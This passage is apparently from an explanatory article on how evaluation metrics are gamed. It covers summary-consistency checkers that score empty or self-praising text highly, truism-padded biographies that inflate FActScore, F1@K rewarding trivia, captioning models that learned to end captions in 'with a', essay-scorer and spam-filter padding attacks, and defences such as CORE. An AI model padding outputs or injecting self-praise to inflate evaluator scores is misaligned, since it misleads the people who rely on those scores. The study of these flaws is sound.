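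This explanation fits the self-assertions less well. When "The summary entails the information the document discusses" was the entire summary, it scored 0.99 on SummaC-Conv and 0.93 on AlignScore. The sentence is plainly false in that case, so a checker that evaluated its meaning should have given it a low score.

A second possible cause is the training data. A scorer learns to recognize unsupported claims from examples, which developers mostly create by altering true text. Zhong and colleagues made UniEval's inconsistent summaries using four rules from Chen and colleagues, such as editing a number. Laban and colleagues fitted SummaC-Conv's final layer on 10,000 artificial examples from FactCC, produced by similar edits.

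MiniCheck instead used GPT-4 to write documents in which each fact in a claim needs two sentences to support it, and then to write new versions that omit one of those sentences and so no longer support the claim. It also merged subsets of a claim's facts into shorter claims, explicitly excluding the empty subset. Claims that state no facts, arguably including "The document discusses", therefore never appear in this part of the training data.

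In all three cases, an unsupported claim is one that contains a wrong or missing fact. A model could do well in training by flagging suspicious facts and approving any text that has none. UniEval's training data does include dull replies as negative examples, but only for judging how engaging a chatbot reply is. A small model wrote these replies from just one sentence, which tended to make them uninformative. The training data for consistency has no comparable examples.

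AlignScore is a problem for this explanation because it gave an empty phrase 0.93 despite having far more varied training than MiniCheck. It was trained on 4.7 million pairs of texts, while MiniCheck used 35,000 examples. The pairs came from datasets for seven tasks, including paraphrase detection and information retrieval, where the negative pairs are probably often unrelated texts instead of damaged facts. The explanation could be tested directly by adding empty sentences to the training data, labelled as unsupported, and checking whether the phrase's score falls. Ramprasad and Wallace did not try this.

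Entailment models may also pick up cues from the claim alone. Most entailment datasets pair a source text with a sentence that a person wrote for the dataset, and *MiniCheck* notes that such human-written data is known to introduce artifacts. For example, if the writers tend to keep supported sentences general and put negations in contradictory ones, a model can often predict the label without using the source. It would then give higher scores to vague sentences and lower scores to harmless negations, and several factuality metrics do penalise harmless negations.

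The wording of the task may be another cue. UniEval's prompt is a question about whether "this claim" is "consistent with the document", and the self-assertion that Ramprasad and Wallace wrote for UniEval repeats almost all of those words.

Scoring the phrases against a blank source could separate these explanations. A blank source has no content to support "The document discusses", so if the phrase still scored 0.98, the score could not come from support in the source. Using a different document wouldn't help, because the phrase fits any document with text.

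SummaC-Conv may have another weakness, also untested. A specific fact usually has one or two supporting sentences in a document, while a remark about "the information the document discusses" could get some support from nearly all of them. SummaC-ZS uses only the strongest match, but SummaC-Conv uses the whole distribution and might score weak support from many sentences higher than strong support from one.

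### Replacing the summary with praise for itself

He et al. tested the effect of task wording on UniEval more directly, with what they call an injection test. They took 100 news articles with human-written summaries and replaced every summary with the same worthless text, using two versions of that text. One version began with "yes" and claimed to be a coherent, consistent and relevant summary, which covers three of the four qualities that UniEval scores. The other also began with "yes" but claimed only to be a really good summary.

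| Score | Human-written summaries | Text naming three qualities | Text calling itself good |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval overall | 0.864 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| Coherence | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.777 |
| Consistency | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.756 |
| Fluency | 0.919 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Relevance | 0.781 | 0.900 | 0.856 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.286 | 0.126 | 0.098 |

The version that named the qualities scored higher overall than the real summaries. Nearly three quarters of its advantage came from relevance, even though it mentions nothing in the article. Some of the rest is deserved, because the text is easy to read and fluency is one of the four scores. On consistency, it matched but did not beat the human-written summaries, despite containing no information.

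Praise that named the qualities scored 0.857 for consistency, while vaguer praise scored 0.756. This supports the idea that UniEval responds to words from its own question, although the two texts also differ in length. He and colleagues suspect the cause is language models' general tendency to make their output agree with the text they are given, but they didn't test this. Both texts also contain an answer to UniEval's question, unlike "The document discusses", so the result may not apply to ordinary padding.

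The test replaced the summaries with the empty text instead of adding to them, so it measures a, the score of the empty text alone. UniEval averages consistency over sentences, so the formula predicts how appending the text would change that score. It would barely affect a summary that already scores 0.859, but it would raise one that scores 0.48. The formula doesn't apply to coherence and relevance because UniEval scores them on the whole text.

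He et al. point out that a low score on a traditional metric such as ROUGE can expose this kind of cheating. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares with a human-written reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. It fell by more than half when the worthless text replaced the summary. ROUGE-L would be much less useful for detecting padding, because an added sentence leaves the summary's own words in place and would lower the score only slightly, due to the extra length.

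## Can true but trivial claims inflate factual precision?

True but trivial claims can inflate factual precision. A metric for factual precision can give full credit to a truism such as "Song Kang has a name", whereas a phrase such as "The document discusses" gives it few claims to count. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write biographies made of such truisms. These scored 83.0% on FActScore, a popular factual precision metric, compared with 54.0% for the original model's ordinary biographies.

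### From an answer to a list of claims

The usual name for the method is decompose-then-verify. A language model breaks the answer into short claims, the metric looks for evidence on each one in Wikipedia or through a web search, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

precision = S / (S + N).

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores individual claims because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims per sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so precision is an average. Like an average over sentences, it rises whenever the added claims are supported at a higher rate than the existing ones.

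In the original study, freelancers marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims count against the score, so a digression would have lowered it. The automatic version asks a model whether each claim is true or false, with no option for irrelevant claims. Both versions would probably accept "Song Kang has a name", because it is true and about the right person.

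The effect of a sentence with no claim depends on the software. The code that Min (2023) released skips sentences that begin with a few set phrases, such as "Sure" or "Please", and uses a language model to split the rest into facts. A sentence that begins "The document discusses" therefore adds whatever facts the model extracts from it. If an answer yields no facts, the code leaves it out of the average, as it does a refusal, instead of scoring it 0.

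The code also applies a length penalty that is missing from the paper's formula. If an answer has n claims and n is 10 or less, the code multiplies its precision by exp(1 − 10/n), so an answer with five claims keeps only 37% of its score. This stops a system from scoring 100% with one safe sentence, but any claim, however trivial, counts towards the ten. For example, an answer with three correct claims out of five scores 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22. Adding five truisms gives it eight correct claims out of ten and removes the penalty, which raises the score to 0.80. The penalty has no effect above ten claims, and Min notes that it usually doesn't change the ranking of systems.

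SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends FActScore's method beyond biographies. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE uses FActScore's instructions to split text into claims, rewrites vague references, and then checks whether each claim is relevant enough to verify. A sentence that makes no claim can end up on the list of claims, but the relevance check may remove it.

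Song and colleagues' metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state in the real world. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. A phrase like "The document discusses" should yield no claims and leave the score unchanged. In stories written by GPT-4, the extractor found only 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.08 in biographies.

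Truisms are harder to exclude by this rule. *VERISCORE* gives Westborough being a town in Worcester, Massachusetts, as an example of a "state", and "The PlayStation 4 is a product" has much the same form. Song et al. do object to trivial claims, and criticise SAFE for extracting "3.2 is a number". Their three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims 93% of the time. But to save money, Song et al. ran SAFE without its relevance check, a step that might have removed some of the worst examples.

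Trivial claims can also appear in text that nobody has padded. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", from a description of Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that splitting has no clear endpoint, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York can eventually yield "California exists". The same text can therefore get different precision scores from different splitters.

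### A recall term that pays for trivia

Precision alone favours answers that contain very little. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with recall in a score called F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The score is 0 if S is 0. While S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

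F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K).

Each new supported claim adds 2 to the numerator and only 1 to the denominator, so the score rises even if the claim is uninformative. The table compares three ways to change an answer that has ten supported and ten unsupported claims, with K set to 64.

| Change | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
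| Delete all ten errors | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Correct all ten errors | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Add forty trivial truths | 50 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Adding forty truisms raises the score far more than correcting all ten mistakes does, even though it leaves the mistakes in place. The truisms raise precision from 0.50 to 0.83, and the recall term, which is meant to stop short answers from scoring highest, makes the gain in the overall score larger.

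The formula also rewards guessing. While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S/(S + N + K), which is half the current F1@K. In the example, that threshold is about 12%, compared with 50% for precision alone.

A K of 64 is high for many tasks. Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of text, as the median number of claims in all the models' answers, and got 26 for biographies and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot requests. With K at 26, the forty truisms would raise the score from 0.43 to 0.91, and sixteen would be enough for full recall. Because K is a median across models, it rises if most systems pad their answers, and a system that answers briefly then loses recall even though its own answers haven't changed.

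Song et al. acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs and doubt that longer is always better. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0, while a later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. They attribute the difference to recall. These were ordinary answers, and the longer ones may well have told readers more, so the comparison shows the effect of length but doesn't test whether trivial claims raise the score.

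*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that longer responses had lower factual precision, mainly because the models ran out of facts they could state correctly. Truisms get around this limit, since a model needs almost no information about a person to write that he exists.

F1@K is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to leave out uncertain claims, uses VeriScore as its main metric, with K set to a median and GPT-5 as the underlying model. A stronger model may judge each claim more accurately, but that doesn't solve the problem of true padding.

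### Biographies made of truisms

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could raise its precision by writing badly on purpose. They wrote two kinds of poor biography by hand for five people. The uninformative kind makes statements that are true of nearly anyone, such as "Toyoko Tokiwa has weight". The repetitive kind rewords one easy fact about twenty times, saying, for example, that Adil Rami plays football, is a footballer and competes in football. These examples also encouraged the model to list several alternatives when it was unsure about a fact.

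They used the examples to prompt Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, for more biographies in each style. They then fine-tuned both Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the results. The new biographies covered 1,024 people, of whom they kept 112 for testing. At test time, they prompted the tuned models for biographies with no instruction to be trivial.

On FActScore, ordinary Mistral biographies scored 54.0%, uninformative ones 83.0% and repetitive ones 78.0%. Uninformative biographies from GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2%, well above Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2 scored only 35.4% when trained to repeat itself, probably because repetition raises the score only if the model knows at least one true fact about the person, which truisms don't require.

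The gain varied a good deal by subject. The table gives Mistral's scores for all four subjects that Jiang et al. tried.

| Subject and metric | Ordinary | Uninformative | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
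| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |

Trivial claims could add little where ordinary answers already scored about 80%, and on medical questions the uninformative style gained almost nothing. The attack helps most when a system gets many facts wrong. SAFE was vulnerable on biographies despite its relevance check, probably because a truism about a person is still about that person. Jiang et al. reported precision, not F1@K, and did not try the attack on VeriScore.

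One could defend a high precision score for a biography made only of truisms, since it contains few errors. Jiang et al. addressed this objection with a second experiment, in which they added errors. They took a clean biography, extracted the claims that FActScore judged to be supported, and had GPT-3.5 make each one false with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the resulting claims into a readable summary, and Jiang et al. then appended sentences from the tuned models to it.

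With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on FActScore. In a supplementary run with repetitive filler, fewer than ten sentences were enough. Nobody would prefer a biography with half its facts falsified and a list of truisms at the end, so these are padding exploits.

However, the gap in precision between the corrupted and clean versions may have been small before filler was added. The corrupted version is built only from claims that were originally supported, so its precision should start near 50%. Clean biographies also contain errors, and Mistral's averaged only 54.0%. The experiment shows that filler can hide serious damage, but a clean text with very few errors would be harder to outscore.

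### Choosing which claims to count

CORE, the repair that Jiang and colleagues propose, works between splitting and verification. It selects a subset of the claims, and the metric then calculates precision on that subset alone. Let xᵢ be 1 if claim i is selected and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the claim's weight. CORE solves an integer programme, a search for the best set of yes-or-no choices:

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, with xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse.

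The constraint removes repetition. If twenty sentences all state that Adil Rami is a footballer and each entails the others, CORE can keep only one. Another constraint requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences, because the model that splits sentences into claims sometimes produces claims the sentences don't support.

With equal weights, CORE could keep "Michael Collins was a pilot" instead of the more informative "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", which entails it. CORE therefore weights each claim by how surprising it is, using the same formula as *FrankenReport*, −log P(c | H), where c is the claim and H is a set of truisms about the topic. For biographies, H has nine entries, including that the person exists, breathes and has some abilities. With natural logarithms, a claim that is 95% likely for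 anyone has a weight of 0.05, and a claim that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. In practice, a trained model estimates the claim's probability given each truism separately, and CORE uses the highest estimate.

CORE would select a truism with even a tiny positive weight if the truism conflicted with no other claim. It therefore subtracts a small constant from the weights, which makes those of the most predictable claims negative. It also uses an ordinary entailment model to help exclude claims that follow from a truism. The weights affect only which claims are selected, and all selected claims count equally.

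With CORE, FActScore gives ordinary Mistral biographies 49.6%, uninformative ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%. CORE lowers the score of GPT-2's uninformative biographies from 82.2% to 0.68%. In the experiment with corrupted biographies, the adjusted score stays fairly stable as filler is added and never exceeds the clean version's score.

The weights also deal with a trick that involves no trivia. Suppose a model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed heads and tails. A splitter that produces "The coin lands heads" and "The coin lands tails" guarantees one true claim out of two, or 50%. If the list also contains the combined claim, CORE has to choose between that claim and its two halves, because it entails both. It keeps the combined claim whenever

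P(both) < P(heads) × P(tails).

The left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, so CORE keeps the combined claim. That claim is false, so the score is 0. This works only if the splitter leaves the combined claim on the list. If "heads" and "tails" were the only claims, the constraint would let CORE keep both, because neither entails the other even though they contradict each other.

### How far to trust the filter

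Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may not stop every kind of text written to get a high score, and that it is only as good as the models that judge entailment and surprise. To test how much the entailment model matters, they swapped it for two others and found that scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or better. But they ran this check on ordinary Mistral output, so it doesn't show how the models compare on text written to mislead them.

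A bigger concern is that the test used much the same truisms that the list was designed to catch. The list for biographies includes existing, breathing, having abilities and being known by somebody, all of which also appear in the examples that Jiang et al. wrote for the uninformative style. A better test would use easy facts that are missing from the list, such as a footballer having trained with teammates. Subjects other than biography need their own lists, which a user has to write or get from a language model.

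Selecting claims by surprise may also be too harsh. If twenty rewordings of one fact shrink to a single claim, and the fact is usually true, the score should stay fairly high. But the repetitive Mistral biographies fell from 78.0% to 21.9%. One possible reason is that CORE keeps the most surprising wording, which is also the most likely to be wrong. The examples of repetitive text include "Toyoko Tokiwa is a photographer from Japan" and a version that calls her "acclaimed". CORE would tend to keep the second, which Wikipedia might not support. CORE may also have dropped some of the repeated facts because they were predictable.

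On medical questions, the adjustment lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Those answers may have contained a lot of trivia, or CORE may have discarded useful claims that were easy to predict. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Jiang et al. compared how the metrics behaved without collecting human judgements of which score was right. There is good evidence that CORE catches crude padding in biographies, but it has not been shown to measure ordinary text more accurately.

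### Relevance and importance

More recent studies have looked at a related problem, claims that are true but irrelevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, note that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore credit supported claims even when they have little to do with the question. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from one model trained on a reward of this type.

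Inflation can happen without a deliberate attack, since nobody had told these models to pad. A relevance filter removes off-topic claims, such as a remark about the weather in a biography, but keeps trivial ones like "Song Kang has a name", which CORE's weights are meant to handle. CORE combines the two by multiplying each claim's weight by 1 if a language model judges the claim relevant and by 0 if not.

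Amatya and colleagues also found that the choice of K, the source of evidence and the judging model each changed the results more than any of the five training methods they compared. A small lead on F1@K is therefore weak evidence of better factuality, even if no system pads its answers.

Another approach keeps every claim but stops counting them equally. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights each claim by its importance and calculates

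weighted precision = total weight of true claims / total weight of all claims.

Suppose the twenty original claims in the F1@K example each have a weight of 1, and the forty truisms each have an invented weight of 0.05. Precision then rises from 0.50 to 0.55 instead of 0.83. *MAD-Fact* also measures recall against a reference list of claims, so truisms missing from that list shouldn't raise recall. Someone has to build a reference for each question, and the protection depends on how well it reflects what matters. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also proposes evaluation that takes importance into account. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster replacement for VeriScore, keeps the older rule of extracting every verifiable claim.

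Even informative and relevant additions can make a text worse while raising its precision. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a generated biography of Dick Hanley that combines a swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the year that an American football figure of the same name died, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one man or the other, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore, but a reader will think it describes a single person, who never existed.

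Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and verifies each group against a single Wikipedia page. Human annotators who applied it to biographies by two open models got scores 8% to 16% lower than with FActScore. CORE isn't designed to catch this error. A year of death is surprising given the truisms, no other claim entails it, and it looks relevant, so CORE would probably select it and FActScore would count it as true.

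## Which earlier metrics were gamed in similar ways?

Earlier scorers for translations, image captions, student essays and email all gave good scores to worthless text. A two-word translation could get perfect precision, a captioning program learned to end captions at "with a", and spammers could get blocked mail through a filter by adding innocent words. Designers fixed the translation and caption metrics by changing their formulas, but they had to rely on warning flags and retraining for essay scorers and spam filters.

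### BLEU and the two-word translation

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) wanted a cheap substitute for human judges of translation. Their metric compares a machine translation with one or more human translations, called references. It starts from precision, which here means the share of the machine translation's words that also appear in a reference.

Plain precision, the share of a translation's words that occur in a reference, rewards repetition. In one example from the BLEU paper, the translation is "the the the the the the the". Every word occurs in the reference "The cat is on the mat", so the precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore counts a word only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, a rule known as clipping. "The" occurs twice in that reference, so the precision drops to 2/7. BLEU applies the same rule to sequences of two, three and four words.

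Clipping doesn't help when the translation is too short. Another example consists of just "of the", where the references are sentences of 16 to 18 words about an army obeying its party. Both words occur in a reference, and so does the pair, so precision is perfect. Papineni and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a brevity penalty:

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

where c is the total length of all the translations in the test and r is the total length of the references closest to them in length. If every translation in a test had two words and every reference had 16, the penalty would be exp(−7), or less than a thousandth.

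BLEU has no penalty for long translations because extra words already lower precision. Adding four words that appear in no reference to a perfect 16-word translation cuts its word precision from 1 to 0.8. But padding can raise the score of translations that are too short, because it reduces the brevity penalty. Suppose every translation in a test has eight words and exactly matches the first half of a 16-word reference. Precision is perfect, so BLEU equals the brevity penalty factor, 0.37. Adding four meaningless words to each translation lowers the average precision to 0.61 but raises the penalty factor to 0.72, and BLEU rises to 0.44. The length penalty in the FActScore code has the same side effect, since truisms help a short answer reach ten claims.

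The usual way to penalize translations that are too short is to measure recall, the share of the reference's words that the translation contains. Papineni and colleagues rejected recall because, with several references, it can reward a translator for adding words that make a sentence worse. In an invented example, the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The translation "I always invariably perpetually do" contains all five of the words they use, while the correct "I always do" contains only three.

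### ROUGE and the length of summaries

ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, began as a recall metric. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) note in *CIDEr* that it therefore tends to reward long sentences. Adding words to a summary can raise recall but never lower it, because the length of the reference is fixed. A program that returned the whole source document would probably score very well.

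Evaluation campaigns dealt with this by asking every system for a summary of the same length, and good practice was to cut longer summaries down before scoring them. Under such a limit an empty sentence has a cost, because it takes up space that a useful one could fill. Until about 2015, most researchers reported recall. They then moved to F1, which combines recall with precision and so can penalise a summary for being long. With M matching words, C words in the summary and L words in the reference,

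F1 = 2M / (C + L).

Extra words therefore raise F1 whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current score. For a summary that scores 0.40, more than one in five of the added words must be a new match. Even "The document discusses" would raise that score if the reference contained one more "the" than the summary did. The gain would be less than 0.01 for a 50-word summary and a 50-word reference, but a sentence copied from the source could contain many more matches. F1 removes the reward for returning the whole document, but it still doesn't allow a fair comparison between a system that writes 50 words and one that writes 100.

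### Captions that end in "with a"

The closest early parallel to "The document discusses" comes from image captioning. A program trained to score well on a metric wrote captions containing fragments of empty text, although nobody had asked for them and the metric already had defences against gaming.

CIDEr scores an image caption by comparing it with several human captions of the same image. It counts every sequence of one to four words, gives less weight to sequences that are common across all images, and averages the similarity between the caption's weighted counts and those of each human caption. Vedantam and colleagues found that writing a long sentence that repeated words likely to match could raise the score. Because they expected people to tune programs to the metric, they also proposed CIDEr-D, a version that is harder to game.

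CIDEr-D makes three changes. It no longer treats "fish" and "fishing" as the same word. It multiplies the similarity to each human caption by

exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 6,

where d is the difference in length, in words. A caption that is three words too long keeps 88% of its score, and one that is twelve words too long keeps 14%. Finally, since a program could still repeat a phrase until the caption was the right length, CIDEr-D clips counts much as BLEU does.

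CIDEr-D's rankings correlated at 0.94 with those of the original metric, so its defences against gaming changed little for ordinary captions, but this doesn't show that they worked. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a public server for scoring captions, adopted CIDEr-D. The paper uses "gaming" to mean that a sentence people judge to be poor tends to get a high score from a metric.

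In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained captioning models directly on CIDEr-D. They began with a model that had learned to imitate human captions. For each image, the model wrote one caption by picking words at random according to their probabilities and another by always picking the most likely next word. Both captions were scored with CIDEr-D. Training then made the random caption's words more likely if it scored higher than the other caption and less likely if it scored lower, regardless of the reason for the difference.

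The method raised one model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 and also raised its scores on three other metrics. The best combination of models scored 114.7 on the public server, where the previous record was 104.9.

But Rennie and colleagues first had to solve a problem, which they describe in an appendix. Captioning models finish a sentence by producing a special end marker. When the score ignored that marker, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains.

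The appendix doesn't explain why the fragments scored well, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose the caption so far is "a man riding a horse", and some of the human captions continue "with a hat" or "with a dog". Adding "with a" matches all of these. Stopping there is safer than adding a noun, because a wrong noun matches nothing and CIDEr gives rare words a high weight.

Neither clipping nor the length penalty prevents this. "With a" occurs only once in the caption, so clipping has no effect. The length penalty can even favour adding the fragment. If the human captions have ten words and the model's has eight, two more words raise the factor that multiplies the score from 0.95 to 1.

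Rennie and colleagues solved the problem by counting the end marker as a word. Human captions end with words like "hat" or "horse" and almost never with "a". A caption that stops at "with a" now contains "a" followed by the end marker, a sequence that hardly any human caption shares, and it misses the matches that a proper ending could have produced. The penalty comes entirely from these longer sequences, because the marker itself occurs in the captions of every image and CIDEr gives such a word a weight of log 1, which is zero.

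The appendix reports that this change "completely resolved" the issue, but gives no count of fragments before or after. It also states that the reward has to include the first end marker and nothing after it. Without that marker in the score, the model isn't rewarded for finishing a sentence, and the captions run on.

Complete sentences can contain padding too. For a picture of a boat in an unusual setting, one set of trained models gave "a scooter parked in front of a building with a building" as its fifth choice of caption. This can't fairly be blamed on CIDEr-D, because models trained only to imitate human captions also wrote strange captions for unusual pictures.

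When Rennie and colleagues trained a model on METEOR instead, its METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but its CIDEr score fell from 90.9 to 80.5, and BLEU and ROUGE also fell. METEOR gives recall more weight than precision, so longer captions may explain the result, though the paper doesn't report their lengths. A gain on the training metric alongside losses on all the others is a useful warning sign, but checking for it would have missed the "with a" problem if those fragments also raised the other scores.

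*CIDEr-R* (2021) criticizes the length penalty for punishing a difference of, say, five words equally whether the human caption is short or long. Its replacement divides by the square of the human caption's length, which allows more leeway when that caption is longer. It also adds a separate penalty for repetition.

### Essays written for a machine

Automated essay scoring is older than any of these metrics. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* dates it to Project Essay Grade in 1966. The main products since 1990 have been Vantage's IntelliMetric, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, and e-rater from Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation. Advocates first defended these products by showing that their scores closely matched human graders' marks.

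Length illustrates a gap in that defence. In a timed exam, students who write well probably also write more, so a program fitted to human marks can use length as a substitute for quality and still agree with the graders most of the time. That agreement is little evidence of how the program would mark a student who knows how it works and fills a page with empty sentences. Perelman argues against automated scoring partly on the basis of the relation between length, marks and the time allowed.

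ETS itself investigated the risk. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited outsiders to try to write essays that e-rater would score wrongly. The writers included writing specialists, linguists, and experts in testing and software, according to an annotated bibliography from the National Council of Teachers of English in the United States. Powers and colleagues present the results as information about how e-rater may fail if it is the only scorer in a high-stakes exam. Because experts deliberately looked for weaknesses, the test was demanding, but it can't show how often real candidates would find them.

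Perelman later automated the attack. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, he argues that scoring programs measure numerical proxies for good writing. The BABEL Generator produces incoherent essays full of these proxies, and several scoring engines gave them high scores. BABEL writes whole essays instead of adding to existing ones, so its results are comparable to those from replacing a summary with "The document discusses". They don't show how much a few such sentences would raise a genuine essay's score.

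The original study led ETS to add flags for problem essays to newer versions of e-rater, according to a later chapter, *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014). Perelman reports that in 2018 ETS researchers described a further advisory that can identify essays from BABEL. A flag warns that the score may be unreliable but doesn't change the scoring rule. This helps catch essays from a known generator, but a student who adds a few impressive, empty sentences to a real essay may not trigger a flag.

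ETS (2013) also argued against relying on the program alone, stating in its *R&D Connections* series that machines cannot simply replace human graders because the two have different strengths and limitations. It admitted that researchers know little about how human graders reach their marks, which could undermine confidence in programs built to imitate them. If graders favour long essays, a program that copies them perfectly will too.

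### Innocent words in unwanted mail

A spam filter judges whether to block a message, not whether it is well written. But the filters that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied add up evidence word by word, which gives padding a very direct effect. One of them, a naive Bayes filter, calculates

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

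and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. A word that is more common in spam adds to the total, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail subtracts from it. The sales pitch keeps its full weight, but enough innocent words cancel it out. The recipient still gets the same advertisement.

The other filter, a maximum entropy model, also adds up weights, but training sets them to separate the two kinds of mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set each filter so that it blocked 10% of legitimate mail, then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

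| How the attacker chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse |
| The commonest words in online discussions | 898 | 845 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary text than in spam (best source for each filter) | 112 | 149 |
| The first good words found by testing the filter | 59 | 20 |
| The best words found by testing the filter | 29 | 9 |

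Random words backfired because spammers already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Choosing words by comparing their frequency in ordinary text and in spam worked without access to the filter. Ramprasad and Wallace used a similar idea almost twenty years later, when they searched high-scoring summaries for unusually common word pairs and found "document discusses".

Sending test messages to the filter was even more effective. The attacker starts with one message that gets through and one that is blocked, then changes one word at a time until two messages differ by a single word but only one gets through. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message to see which words help it get through. Finding a list of good words took a few thousand test messages, and finding a list of the best ones took more than 60,000.

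The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but adding nine well-chosen words to a spam message got it past the filter half the time. The filter's extra accuracy came with larger weights on individual words, which gave attackers more to exploit. Training it to use smaller weights forced attackers to add 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

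A sum is also easier to game than an average because it has no limit. Each good word shifts it by the same amount, no matter how many came before, so any message will get through with enough good words.

The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter often on recent spam, so that overused good words stop counting as signs of legitimate mail. They also considered having the filter look for lists of unrelated words, but the attacker could work the words into plausible sentences. The filter could give inconsistent answers to hide its threshold, but the attacker could average the results of more tests, and the inconsistency would cause more mistakes on ordinary mail.

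In Lowd and Meek's trial, the best-word attack made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and maximum entropy 99.9% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The test favoured the filters, because the attacker couldn't search for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek also used results on test data to choose how heavily to weight the padded messages. They call the experiment preliminary and say that success depends on whether the filter or the spammer adapts faster.

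### Formulas and learned scorers

Each of these scorers rewarded something that usually accompanies good text, such as shared words, a normal length or an innocent vocabulary, which raised the scores of bad text that had it too. They differ in how far a designer could trace and remove the fault.

BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr calculate their scores from word counts with a short formula, so anyone can work out on paper why "of the" scores well and how a new term would change that. The first repair may not be enough, as happened with the "with a" captions, but the second repair there needed only one extra token. These metrics also compare the text with something a person wrote, and most empty sentences match very little of it. When AlignScore and UniEval check consistency, they compare the summary only with the source document, and an empty sentence can score higher than any other sentence in the summary.

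Developers can still change the visible parts of a learned scorer, for example by replacing an average with a minimum. They can also correct its results from outside, as chatbot leaderboards do with length-controlled win rates. But they can't delete a line of code to remove the 0.93 that AlignScore gives an empty phrase, because that score comes from the combined effect of millions of trained weights.

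Spam filters show that reading a model's weights may not be enough to prevent gaming. A naive Bayes filter has a separate weight for every word, so its owner can see which words an attacker would use. But Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features, and many of the words that help spammers also help the filter recognize legitimate mail. Setting those words' weights to zero would cause the filter to block more legitimate mail.

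## Do LLM judges reward padding?

Some LLM judges reward padding heavily and others hardly at all, and the kind of padding matters as much as the model. In one 2026 test, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 41% of pairs when the worse answer was padded to about twice its length, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on 6%. A commercial system that grades short student answers with GPT-5 models gave almost the same grades after its developers added meaningless sentences to the answers, and lower grades when they pasted each answer in twice.

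### The repetitive-list test

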